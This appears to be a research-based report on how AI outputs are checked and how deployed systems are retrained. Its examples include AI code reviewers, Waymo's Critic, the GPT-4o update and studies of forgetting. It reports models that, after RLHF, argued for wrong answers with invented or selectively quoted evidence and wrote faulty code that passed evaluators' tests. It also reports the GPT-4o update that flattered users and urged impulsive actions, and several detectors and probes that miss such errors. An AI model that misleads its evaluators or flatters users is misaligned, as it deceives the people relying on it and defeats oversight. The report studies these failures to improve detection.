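| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The evaluators used the full three minutes for the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after training, so lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes. Most of them made more mistakes after training, so the result isn't due to a few careless people.

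The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and backed them with invented or selectively quoted evidence that people found convincing. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the first test an evaluator tried. The programming result partly reflects the study's design, since the reward consisted of simple tests. The general preferences, however, were a common source of feedback.

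Inaccurate rewards seem to be the cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for answers that were actually correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The models are small by current standards, and people with more time or expertise might have been better at checking the answers. But chatbot users often spend less than three minutes checking an answer. User approval also played a part in the GPT-4o update described later.

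The rise from 41% to 65% can reverse what a detector trained on approval learns, because it crosses 50%. If evaluators approve 41% of the wrong answers of a certain kind, most labels on those answers are still right, and with enough examples a detector can learn to flag them. If evaluators approve 65%, most of the labels mark the answers as correct, and the detector learns to pass them. Collecting more of these labels makes it more confident in that mistake. In the earlier calculation of a floor, unnoticed errors went unlabelled, but here they enter the training data labelled as correct. The figures are averages, so some kinds of error would cross the halfway point sooner than others.

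An ordinary test would not reveal the problem either. A detector that copied the evaluators perfectly would appear to have 100% recall if the developer tested it on their verdicts, even though its real recall on the questions would have fallen from 59% to 35%.

Detecting errors from a model's internal activity may not help either. Wen and colleagues tried this with a probe, a small classifier that reads that activity, but it did little better than guessing on the errors that RLHF had made more convincing. A similar probe had almost perfectly recognised faulty code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it.

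Groups of three to five people produced the reference answers for the reading questions, working without a time limit. The random checks described earlier, of outputs that had passed, would also need reviewers who aren't rushed, because rushed reviewers would probably approve many of the same errors.

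## Deployed error detectors that learn from use

Software developers can judge a reported error better than most users because they know the code and can test it. In most projects, a programmer submits each change as a pull request, which someone else reviews before it is merged into the main code. Automated tools now review many pull requests and comment on possible bugs. The programmer then changes the code or leaves it alone, so most comments get a visible response.

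Demand for these reviewers has grown because AI now writes code faster than people can check it. Copilot's reviewer handles more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*.

### Bugbot's forty experiments

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, released a reviewer named Bugbot in July 2025. An early version read each change eight times, with the parts in a different order each time. It dropped any bug found in only one reading, and another model then checked the rest for false alarms.

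Cursor's engineers first judged new versions of Bugbot by asking colleagues for their impressions. *Building a better Bugbot* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the measure they later adopted, the resolution rate, which is the share of flagged bugs that the programmer has fixed by the time the change is merged. A language model compares the flagged bugs with the final code and classifies each as fixed or not. Cursor checked these classifications with the programmers and found nearly all of them correct. The engineers also tested new versions on BugBench, a collection of real code changes in which people had marked the bugs.

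By January 2026, Cursor had run 40 major experiments. The company reported the figures in the first two rows of the table, giving the later share as "over 70%", and the other two rows follow from them.

| Bugbot | July 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flags per run | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Share of flags fixed | 52% | 70% |
| Fixed flags per run | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Unfixed flags per run | 0.19 | 0.21 |

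Bugbot reported more bugs than before, so it did not raise its resolution rate just by reporting only the most obvious ones. Programmers fixed nearly all of the additional bugs, and the number of unfixed flags hardly changed.

This suggests that recall rose too. If pull requests contained as many bugs in January as in July, and the fixed flags were real bugs, Bugbot's recall more than doubled. Its actual recall is unknown because it depends on how many bugs there were to find. Recall would have risen from 21% to 49% if pull requests averaged one bug each, but from 4% to 10% if they averaged five. The number of bugs may also have changed as AI wrote more of the code.

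In these experiments, engineers used programmers' reactions to choose between designs for Bugbot, not to retrain it. Many of the designs they tried made the results worse. The largest gain came from turning Bugbot into an agent that decides which parts of the code to investigate. Earlier prompts had restrained the model to prevent false alarms. The agent was too cautious, so the engineers instead told it to investigate every suspicious pattern.

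### Rules learned from reviews

In April 2026, Cursor added a way for Bugbot to learn from individual projects without an engineer's involvement. Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, lists three signals that the system collects from merged pull requests:

- **Reactions:** a thumbs-down on a comment means that the programmer didn't find it useful.
- **Replies:** programmers explain what was wrong with a comment or how it could have been better.
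- **Human reviews:** other reviewers point out problems that Bugbot missed.

The system turns these signals into candidate rules, which it keeps evaluating on new pull requests. If enough evidence supports a candidate, it becomes active and starts to influence reviews. If an active rule draws consistently negative reactions, the system can disable it. Programmers can also edit or delete rules.

A rule is an extra instruction that Bugbot receives with its task, so learning one doesn't change the model's weights. A rule learned on one project therefore doesn't make the underlying model better at finding bugs elsewhere. By the time of the announcement, users had enabled the feature in more than 110,000 code repositories, and Bugbot had generated more than 44,000 rules, or about two for every five repositories.

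Of the three signals, human reviews help recall the most because they reveal errors that Bugbot missed. Reactions and replies concern only what Bugbot flagged, so they mainly help to reduce false alarms, and they could also suppress correct warnings. For example, a team might keep dismissing warnings about a rare crash because it doesn't think the crash will happen. A rule that stops these warnings would raise the resolution rate even if the team is wrong. Bugs that neither Bugbot nor a person notices don't lead to any rules.

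The resolution rate had reached 78% by April, but Zhao attributes all progress up to that point to offline experiments. Neither the announcement nor the release note, Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support*, compares projects that use learned rules with projects that don't. Learned rules make Bugbot a clear example of a detector that changes with use, but no published evidence yet shows how much they help.

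*From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026), a study of rules of this type at another company, suggests a stricter test. It compared each rule with the discussions it came from, because a programmer changing code after a comment based on a rule doesn't show that the rule preserved what the human reviewer originally meant.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained its coding models, GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, specifically to review code. The reviewer can read the whole repository and run code, whereas many earlier systems saw only the changed lines. Both abilities helped GPT-5 find more critical bugs with fewer false alarms, and the dedicated training improved the results further. CriticGPT influenced the method, but the researchers considered it unsuitable for everyday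 use.

They deliberately gave up some recall for higher precision because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. If *p* is the probability that a comment is right, they want the comments with the highest value of

*p* × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a programmer needs five minutes to check a comment, and a false alarm does damage equivalent to losing another ten. If the bug would waste five hours later, the comment is worthwhile when it has at least a 5% chance of being right, but that rises to at least 75% if the bug would waste only ten minutes. The best threshold therefore depends on the severity of the bug, and projects can adjust the reviewer's priorities with their own instructions.

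When a detector scores a model's output during training, Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms to catch as many mistakes as possible, since no programmer has to read the alarms. They warn against using the same detector for training and for showing errors to programmers. The detector that programmers see also has to guess what the code's author intended, while one used in training can have extra information about the task.

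#### From benchmarks to daily use

OpenAI paid experienced engineers to judge the reviewer's comments on recent changes to open-source projects. They rated fewer of the specially trained model's comments as wrong or unimportant. But Trębacz, in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, said even experienced engineers struggle to judge comments on code they don't maintain. On her own code, she sometimes dismissed a comment, then investigated for an hour before discovering it was right. She concluded that fixed benchmarks aren't enough and that developers also need evidence from real use.

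The system reviews every pull request inside OpenAI, and programmers change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. It comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote on its own. Those comments lead to a change 46% of the time, compared with 53% for comments on human-written code.

Trębacz and colleagues interpret the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer remains effective on AI-written code. However, the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, and their recall test gives some reason for concern. The reviewer found a smaller share of the known bugs in Codex's code than in human code, and its recall fell faster on Codex's code when it had less computing time. The known bugs came from an earlier reviewer's comments that people had confirmed, so the test can't measure how often both reviewers miss the same bug.

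When Copilot and Codex review AI-written code, that code now usually comes from the same product. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) counts 166,442 pull requests in which Copilot reviewed code by Copilot and 21,022 in which it reviewed code by another AI product. For Codex, the figures are 37,247 and 5,485. The medical-image study described earlier found that models were especially likely to approve their own errors, but nobody has shown that the effect is equally strong for code.

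#### Reliance on a clean review

Some programmers at OpenAI have begun to treat a lack of comments from the reviewer as proof that code is safe. This is especially risky with a reviewer that stays silent when it is unsure. It could also weaken the feedback, because people who no longer look for bugs themselves won't report the ones the reviewer missed.

Trębacz and colleagues report seeing fewer merged changes that later needed a bug fix. This would be good evidence that the reviewer prevents errors, but they give no figures or comparison group. They also hope to train on reactions from real use, but they don't report how the reviewer's precision or recall changed over successive rounds of such training.

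### A critic trained on what happened to the code

OpenHands, a company with an open-source coding agent, trained a critic on evidence from real use. The critic scores the agent's entire attempt at a task, including the commands it ran. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that scoring takes about a second, fast enough to stop a failing attempt or start another one while the user is still working.

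Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, divided about 38,000 conversations into 150,000 segments. Each segment runs from a user's request to the point where the agent reports that it has finished. They used two outcomes as labels:

- **Merge:** whether the project accepted the pull request to which the segment contributed. Only 6% of segments had this label.
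- **Code survival:** the share of the segment's lines that remained in the final merged version. Only 4% had this label.

Merged code isn't always evidence that the agent made no error, because a person may have repaired or replaced the agent's code first. Code survival is more specific, since it measures what remained of each segment. But users can delete correct code because they changed their minds, or keep faulty code because nobody noticed the fault.

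To learn from the unlabelled segments, the researchers had OpenAI's o3 model mark each segment for 24 features, such as whether the agent had misunderstood the request, skipped tests or frustrated the user. The critic, a model with 4 billion parameters, learned to predict both these features and the outcomes. Most of its training data therefore came from o3's judgement.

The table shows how well different versions of the critic predicted outcomes on held-out segments, measured by AUC. AUC is the probability that the critic scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5.

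| What the critic learned from | Merge | Code survival |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks only | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Real outcomes | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Real outcomes and the 24 features | 0.58 | 0.69 |

A critic trained only on benchmark tasks, where software tests supplied the labels, was no better than guessing on real work. This is strong evidence that a detector for everyday use needs data from everyday use. Wang and colleagues also conclude that code survival is the better label, because the critic trained on it scored 0.69 and the other critic scored 0.58. This evidence is weaker, since the two labels were almost equally good without the 24 features and each critic had to predict a different outcome.

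Even the best critic missed most failures. It approved 87% of the segments that counted as successful by code survival, and its precision implies that it also approved about two-thirds of the unsuccessful ones.

The critic can still help choose between attempts. The researchers collected eight solutions to each of 500 programming problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark based on real bug reports. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each wrote four of the eight. On the 148 problems with both right and wrong solutions, the critic picked a right one 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. That is about 24 more problems solved, or roughly 5% of the full set. When the critic chose between four solutions from a single model, the gain was only 2.6 to 3.9 percentage points, so part of the larger gain may come from recognising which model wrote a solution.

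In another test, the researchers fine-tuned a coding model on real segments and measured how many SWE-bench problems it solved. Training on the segments the critic rated highest raised the score from 46.6% to 47.8%, while training on segments whose code had survived completely raised it to 50.4%. Real outcomes were more useful for choosing training data than the critic's predictions of them. The researchers collected only one round of data, so the study doesn't show whether the critic would keep improving.

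### Signals from Copilot's reviewer

Programmers can give Copilot's code review comments a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and GitHub measures whether programmers resolve the flagged problems before merging. GitHub also tests Copilot on code with known problems.

GitHub reports that letting Copilot explore the repository, a redesign similar to Bugbot's, increased positive feedback by 8.1%. A more advanced reasoning model increased it by 6% but made reviews 16% slower. As with Bugbot, the feedback guided product decisions, and GitHub doesn't claim that Copilot retrains itself on the feedback.

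Copilot comments in 71% of its reviews and leaves no comment in the other 29%. GitHub considers no comment better than an unhelpful one. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), an independent study of 7,416 automated comments on AI-written code, gives this view some support. It found that comments were less relevant on average when a bot wrote more of them. But when Copilot doesn't comment, the code may be correct or Copilot may have missed an error. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and code fixes can't distinguish these cases because there is no comment to react to.

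In August 2026, GitHub added a menu that lets programmers give a reason when they close a comment: "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect". This makes the feedback much more useful as a label, because a comment marked "Incorrect" is probably a false alarm, while one marked "Won't fix" can be about a real bug that isn't worth fixing.

### Fixes as a measure of precision

A fix rate roughly estimates precision and depends heavily on what counts as a fix. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) analysed 54,713 comments in 341 Python repositories and counted a comment as resolved when someone had marked the discussion as resolved. Cursor compared Bugbot with its competitors by having a language model check whether programmers had addressed each comment before merging.

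| Reviewer | Resolved, according to Cursor | Resolved, according to Cynthia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's Bugbot | 78.1% | 67.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | 46.7% | 72.9% |
| OpenAI's Codex | 45.1% | 54.8% |

Bugbot leads by a wide margin in Cursor's own comparison but comes second to Copilot in the independent study. The two studies also covered different projects, so neither ranking establishes which reviewer is more accurate.

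The reviewers also flag different kinds of problems. Functional defects, meaning code that is missing or does the wrong thing, accounted for 88% of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex but only 18% of Copilot's. Many of Copilot's resolved comments suggested better documentation or another way to write the same code. A high fix rate for these suggestions is little evidence that a reviewer finds bugs.

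#### Unfixed flags that were right

Zhao treats every unresolved flag as a false positive. To find out why comments remain unresolved, Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 114, the programmer had accepted the comment without marking it resolved, and in another 25, the programmer postponed the change. The programmer considered the suggestion incorrect in only 67 discussions, and in 112 had written the code that way on purpose. Most unresolved comments receive no reply, so these discussions may not be typical. Still, they show that a fix rate can substantially underestimate precision.

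#### Fixed flags that were wrong

A fix rate can also overestimate precision. In the study by Cynthia and colleagues, the best predictor of a resolved comment was whether it included replacement code that the programmer could apply directly. So a company could increase its fix rate by making suggestions easier to accept, without finding more real bugs.

The measure becomes even less reliable when AI agents make the fixes. Bugbot now has a button that applies several of its fixes at once, and *The Verification Stack* (Wang and Smith, 2026) describes an OpenHands tool that changes the code until every automated check passes. If an agent accepts whatever the reviewer flags, a fix no longer shows that a person considered the flag correct, and a label based on that fix would only repeat the reviewer's own judgment.

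A resolved discussion doesn't even guarantee that someone repaired the bug. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) describes a program that should reject zero and negative quantities. One change only reformats the line, a later one rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero, and after a complete repair, a change elsewhere brings the error back. In Alenezi's simulated projects, a rule that treated a concern as resolved once the commented line had changed wrongly did so in 72.9% of the cases where the problem was still present. The projects were small and artificial, so this figure doesn't estimate the error rate on GitHub. Cursor's measure avoids part of the problem by examining the merged code, but it can't detect a bug that returns later.

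### Bugs that reviewers miss

Fix rates contain no information about recall, though some companies report a figure they call recall. Wang and Smith calculate it for the review bot in their own repository by dividing the bot's accepted suggestions by all accepted suggestions from the bot and people together. If people suggest less because the bot has already commented, this figure rises even if the bot finds nothing new. It also omits bugs that neither the bot nor a person noticed.

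A better test starts with bugs that people found by other means. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off*, constructed one from the history of 98 open-source projects:

1. They collected 500 bugs that human reviewers had found before a merge and 500 that people had reported and fixed afterwards.
2. They traced each bug back to the pull request that had introduced it.
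3. They gave AI reviewers that pull request and the repository as it was at the time, without telling them that there was a bug.
4. Three language models judged whether any of the reviewer's five most important comments described the known bug.

The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge but only 64.2% of those that had escaped. The escaped bugs matter most for an extra layer of checking. Bugs that nobody has discovered yet aren't in the test and may be even harder to find. Results were up to 25.5 points lower on code from a large company that the models couldn't have seen in training, partly because more of those bugs required knowledge of the wider project. The test doesn't measure false alarms.

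AI code reviewers can do worse when a wrong change looks convincing. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (2026) tested recent Claude models on attempted bug fixes that were plausible but wrong. Opus rarely rejected correct fixes, but it accepted the wrong fix in 88 of 165 reviews, a recall of 47%. It accepted wrong fixes more often when its reasoning relied on memory of the project's official fix. This suggests that familiarity with a project doesn't always make a model a more careful reviewer, though the difficulty of the fixes could also explain the pattern.

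#### Evidence from merged code

The most direct measure would be the number of bugs that people later find in code a deployed reviewer has passed. Published evidence of this kind is scarce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) comes close with a study of a company that had told its programmers to double their output with AI. Programmers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after an AI-written change than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, which suggests that they were busier overall. After accounting for this, the researchers found no clear difference in bug fixes. The study could link fixes to earlier changes only roughly, and it compares changes by who wrote them, not by who reviewed them.

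Merge rates are easier to obtain but harder to interpret. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) found that projects merged 45.2% of AI-written pull requests that only bots had reviewed, compared with 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed. The automated reviews may have been less helpful, or people may have chosen to review the more promising changes. A lower merge rate also doesn't necessarily mean worse reviewing, because a good reviewer should sometimes prevent a merge.

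### Better models or better feedback

Even a real improvement in a deployed reviewer may have little to do with feedback from its users. In the test by Yang and colleagues, replacing the underlying model was enough to raise the share of bugs found from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, to 71.9% with Claude Opus 5, released that July. Both tests used the same bugs, and the reviewers didn't learn from programmers' reactions in between.

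Companies regularly replace the models in their products, and Cursor's experiments included new models as well as new prompts and designs. Kaplan doesn't separate the effects of these changes. To measure what feedback contributes, a company could run the same model with and without the learned rules, or with and without training on recent reactions, and compare recall and precision on the same set of code changes.

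Fix rates have risen since the first tools. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes* (2025) examined earlier AI reviewers on GitHub and found that programmers had addressed between 0.9% and 19.2% of the tools' comments. Learning from use could have contributed to the rise, but so could better models, stricter filters and easier fixes. Companies also choose which figures to publish about their products, and they have more reason to publish a higher fix rate than a list of missed bugs.

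### Waymo's Critic

Driving provides a contrast because nobody accepts or rejects each decision. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses a detector named the Critic to search recordings of its cars for poor driving. In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company describes the loop as follows:

1. The Critic flags poor driving in the recordings.
2. The company generates better ways to handle the same situations and trains the driving model on them.
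3. The new model drives in a simulator, and the Critic checks whether the problems are gone.
4. Waymo releases the model only after a separate safety review.

The Critic checks for collisions and traffic violations, and also evaluates how smoothly a car turns and how comfortable the braking is. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) states that this automated loop examines millions of miles of real driving each week, far more than people could review. Passengers and local residents also report problems, which gives the company some evidence about errors the Critic missed.

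This loop is mainly meant to improve the driving. Waymo also trains smaller versions of the Critic on the judgements of larger ones, but it gives no figures for the Critic's precision or recall, or for how they have changed. Waymo's low rate of serious crashes is evidence about the whole system and can't show how often the Critic misses poor driving.

Waymo argues that without a good Critic, its driving model would risk "grading its own homework". But the Critic is only partly independent, because it, the driving model and the simulator all derive from the same foundation model, a large general model that Waymo adapts to each task. A flaw in that model could cause the car to handle a situation badly, the Critic to approve the driving, and the simulator to fail to reproduce the danger. The Critic both finds problems and checks the repairs, so it could miss the same kind of error at both stages.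 Passenger reports and records of actual collisions don't depend on the shared model, so they can reveal errors that all three systems miss.

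## Retraining systems in service: reported failures and safeguards

Retraining can make a working system worse, and the developer may not find out until people are using the new version. This sometimes happens because the feedback rewards the wrong behaviour, or because training on new data erases abilities that nobody retested.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

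OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using memory, fresher data and user feedback. One added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer at 0.9 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users rate the honest answer 0.5 on average and the flattering one 0.8.

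| Weight of user ratings (illustration) | Reward for honest answer | Reward for flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 40% | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 60% | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Training favours flattery when the weight exceeds 50%. Two changes that each raise the weight slightly could pass separate tests but together push it above 50%. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and in neither of its statements does it report an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. The ratings probably contributed, but how much is unknown.

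The update passed OpenAI's fixed tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The user trial was a weak check for sycophancy because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and a model that had learned to please people would probably do well on these.

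Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly identified sycophancy during hands-on testing. OpenAI went with the positive results over these impressions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

After two days of monitoring, OpenAI could clearly see the problem. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had detected the fault partly through user feedback, which had probably also helped to cause it.

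OpenAI then said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even if the user trial looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgement. It also planned tests for sycophancy, an optional early trial for interested users, and a list of known limitations with each update. The sycophancy tests should catch this fault if it returns. Giving testers more power to stop a release could also catch faults that no test covers. In its first statement, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction, but this still measures approval and won't reveal errors that users never notice.

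### Why training erases earlier abilities

A neural network's abilities depend on many of the same weights, so training on new examples can damage older abilities. If the new examples don't use those abilities, nothing in the training corrects the damage. This is one reason developers keep the weights of a deployed model fixed between updates. Transformer notes that a model that learned from every conversation could forget its initial training even if all its users meant well, and that malicious users could easily teach it to be racist.

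Developers can easily overlook what a model forgets during retraining. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven models of up to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical material and compared them with the originals on 28 benchmarks. After legal training, the scores of an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model rose by 0.4% on general knowledge and 0.7% on following instructions. Its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%, which a developer who repeated only the first two tests would have missed.

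Supervised fine-tuning caused the most damage in that study, while direct preference optimization caused less and sometimes restored lost abilities. Larger models weren't consistently better or worse at retaining abilities, whereas the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) reports an earlier result in which forgetting increased with size among models of 1 to 7 billion parameters.

Some apparent forgetting is only a change in how a model responds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), all 12 fine-tuned versions scored about 3 points lower on common-sense questions because the test required long answers, but they still had the ability. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a similar case in a model that learned twenty sets of facts one after another. When it failed on an earlier fact, 69% of its wrong answers contained material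 from a later one. It could still answer 77% of questions about unfamiliar facts when the prompt stated them, so the training hadn't ruined its general ability to answer questions. Users get a wrong answer whether or not the model has lost the ability, but if it hasn't, a developer can sometimes fix the problem with a different prompt.

### Replay and on-policy training

The most common defence is replay, which means mixing old training data with the new to protect old abilities. Replay can also help with the new task. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites an experiment in which it made learning up to about twice as data-efficient.

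A company that adapts someone else's model often has no access to its original training data, but the model can generate a substitute. The developers of Jupiter-N, a model based on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, mixed examples from the original training data with examples written by the unmodified model, according to the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026). *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes keeping the model's most confident answers to old prompts, which could also preserve confident mistakes. To protect an error detector, the replayed data would also have to include labelled errors.

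Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare those that had learned the new task equally well. Performance on unrelated older tasks hardly changed with reinforcement learning, but with supervised fine-tuning it fell as the model improved at the new task, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

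The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from its original ones. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

average of log(*p*₀ / *p*)

Here *p*₀ is the probability that the original model assigns to an answer, and *p* is the probability that the retrained model assigns to it. The average is over answers from the original model. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and large if retraining has made the original's usual answers very unlikely. A curve based on this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% with language models. Calculating the quantity requires no data from the old tasks, so a developer can monitor it during training.

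Suppose a question has two equally correct answers, and a model gives the first 40% of the time, the second 10% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Reinforcement learning rewards the correct answers that the model already gives, so the model tends towards giving the first 80% of the time and the second 20%. If the examples for supervised fine-tuning all use the second answer, training moves nearly all the probability to that answer. Both trained models are now always right, but the one trained with supervised fine-tuning has changed much more.

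To find out which part of reinforcement learning helps a model retain old abilities, the researchers tested a version that trained only on the model's own correct answers. It retained old abilities about as well as the full method. Training on both good and bad answers from outside sources gave results similar to supervised fine-tuning. On-policy data, meaning answers the model generates itself during training, therefore seems to matter more than learning from mistakes. In the image experiment, supervised fine-tuning caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the model's original behaviour.

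Shenfeld and colleagues tested small and medium-sized models and don't know whether the pattern holds for the largest ones. Staying close to the original model also doesn't protect against a bad reward. OpenAI used reinforcement learning for the GPT-4o update, and Kongsilp's simulated shopping agents collapsed after training on their own attempts.

### Whether retraining weakens error detection

Most research on forgetting measures how well a model answers questions or follows instructions. The benchmarks of Thede and colleagues cover hallucination but have no category for recognising errors.

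Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made the closest measurement in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*. They taught Qwen3-4B facts about 200 fictional authors, then tested it on HaluEval, which shows a question with one correct and one false answer and asks which is false. They also measured whether the model preferred true answers to common misconceptions, and how well its stated confidence matched its accuracy.

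| Change after training, in points | Ordinary fine-tuning | Training only an adapter | FINCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the new subject | +30.0 | +28.8 | +29.8 |
| Identifying the false answer | −9.8 | −4.3 | +3.3 |
| Preferring truth to misconceptions | −13.9 | −16.4 | −2.6 |
| Squared error of stated confidence (lower is better) | +14.7 | +14.9 | +9.1 |

FINCH is the researchers' own method. They prove that the forgetting in one small training step is at most roughly proportional to

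η√*L*

where η is the size of the step and *L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the current examples. FINCH keeps this product constant by taking smaller steps when the loss is high. If the loss is four times as large, the step is half as large.

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model much better at its new subject but worse at spotting false answers. This result comes from one small model, and choosing between two supplied answers is easier than finding an error in its own work. When the researchers trained it on chemistry or the Galician language instead, only some of the detection benefits appeared. The confidence figures partly reflect falling accuracy. A model that always reported 90% confidence would lose about 11 points on this measure just by becoming 13.9 points less accurate.

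Fine-tuning can also make errors easier to detect. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured how well confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On reading-comprehension questions, a score based on the model's word probabilities improved from 0.06 to 0.36 after one pass through the training data. But further training sometimes made confidence scores less useful, with drops of up to 0.29 from one pass to the next. A confidence threshold that worked before retraining may therefore be wrong afterward.

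Developers could miss such changes because they rarely test for them. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, which encourages guessing. Nobody appears to have measured how many of its own errors a model still recognises after several rounds of retraining for another purpose.

### Pioneer Agent: a loop with regression tests

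*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated retraining system from the company Fastino Labs that tests for regressions, which are new faults in something that used to work, and can return to an earlier version. A large model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, manages the process, and a much smaller model does the everyday work.

In one case study, the small model sorted requests into 30 categories. The requests came from a public benchmark, so an answer key showed which ones it had sorted wrongly: 453 out of 2,999. The system then worked as follows:

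1. **Diagnosis.** The managing model grouped the errors by cause. The small model often confused requests to change the language with requests for a translation, and it put questions that began with "how long" into a general category for time. In this step, the system also sets aside errors that training can't fix and tries new examples to confirm each weakness.
2. **New training data.** It assembled 1,254 examples, which included corrected errors and similar-looking requests that belong in different categories. If a model has already had special training, the system adds some of that earlier data as replay.
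3. **Retraining.** It trained two candidates from the original base model. Because each version depends only on its own dataset, returning to an earlier dataset also undoes a bad update.
4. **Testing.** It tested the better candidate on the 453 errors and on 198 requests that the old model had sorted correctly.
5. **Decision.** By default, a new version must get at least 96% of the earlier errors right and make no more than two new errors on the other requests. It must also pass the tests from the previous round.

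The first new version corrected 450 of the 453 errors and made one new error. This met the stopping rule, but the managing model added 17 examples to fix two of the three remaining errors. The third wasn't worth fixing, because the benchmark had labelled a question about today's weather as one about replacement cards. After retraining, the score fell from 99.3% to 98.5%, so the system restored the first new version.

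The drop to 98.5% is only three or four answers and could be due to chance, but keeping the earlier version had no downside. That version's success is harder to judge. Atreja and colleagues describe an improvement from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the first figure covers all 2,999 requests and the second covers only the 453 errors. The training data also included corrected versions of those errors, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle new requests.

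One new error in 198 requests suggests about 13 among all 2,546 that the old model had sorted correctly, which is few compared with the 450 corrections. But the rule allows up to two new errors each time and compares results only with the previous round, so small losses could accumulate, contrary to Atreja and colleagues' claim that it guarantees performance never declines over successive rounds.

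Another test of Pioneer Agent used three rounds of simulated user data, in which the share of harmful examples rose from 15% to 40%. These examples included questions with false premises and altered numbers. On mathematics problems, Pioneer Agent raised a model's accuracy from 75.9% to 81.2%, while retraining on all the data lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 64.7%. This comparison favours Pioneer Agent because only it could reject a bad version of the model. In a separate test in which every example had a correct label, Pioneer Agent reached 72.2%, compared with 71.2% for training on clean data alone. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from leaving out bad examples.

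One part of the system deals with error detection directly. People tend not to review confident answers, so confident errors may never get a label. Pioneer Agent therefore adjusts the small model's confidence according to its past accuracy in each category:

*w* × past accuracy + (1 − *w*) × stated confidence

If the model states 95% confidence in a category where it has been right 60% of the time, setting *w* = 0.5 lowers that confidence to 77.5%, which makes reviewers more likely to check the answer. The case studies measure the small model's answers, but not how many more errors this adjustment uncovers.

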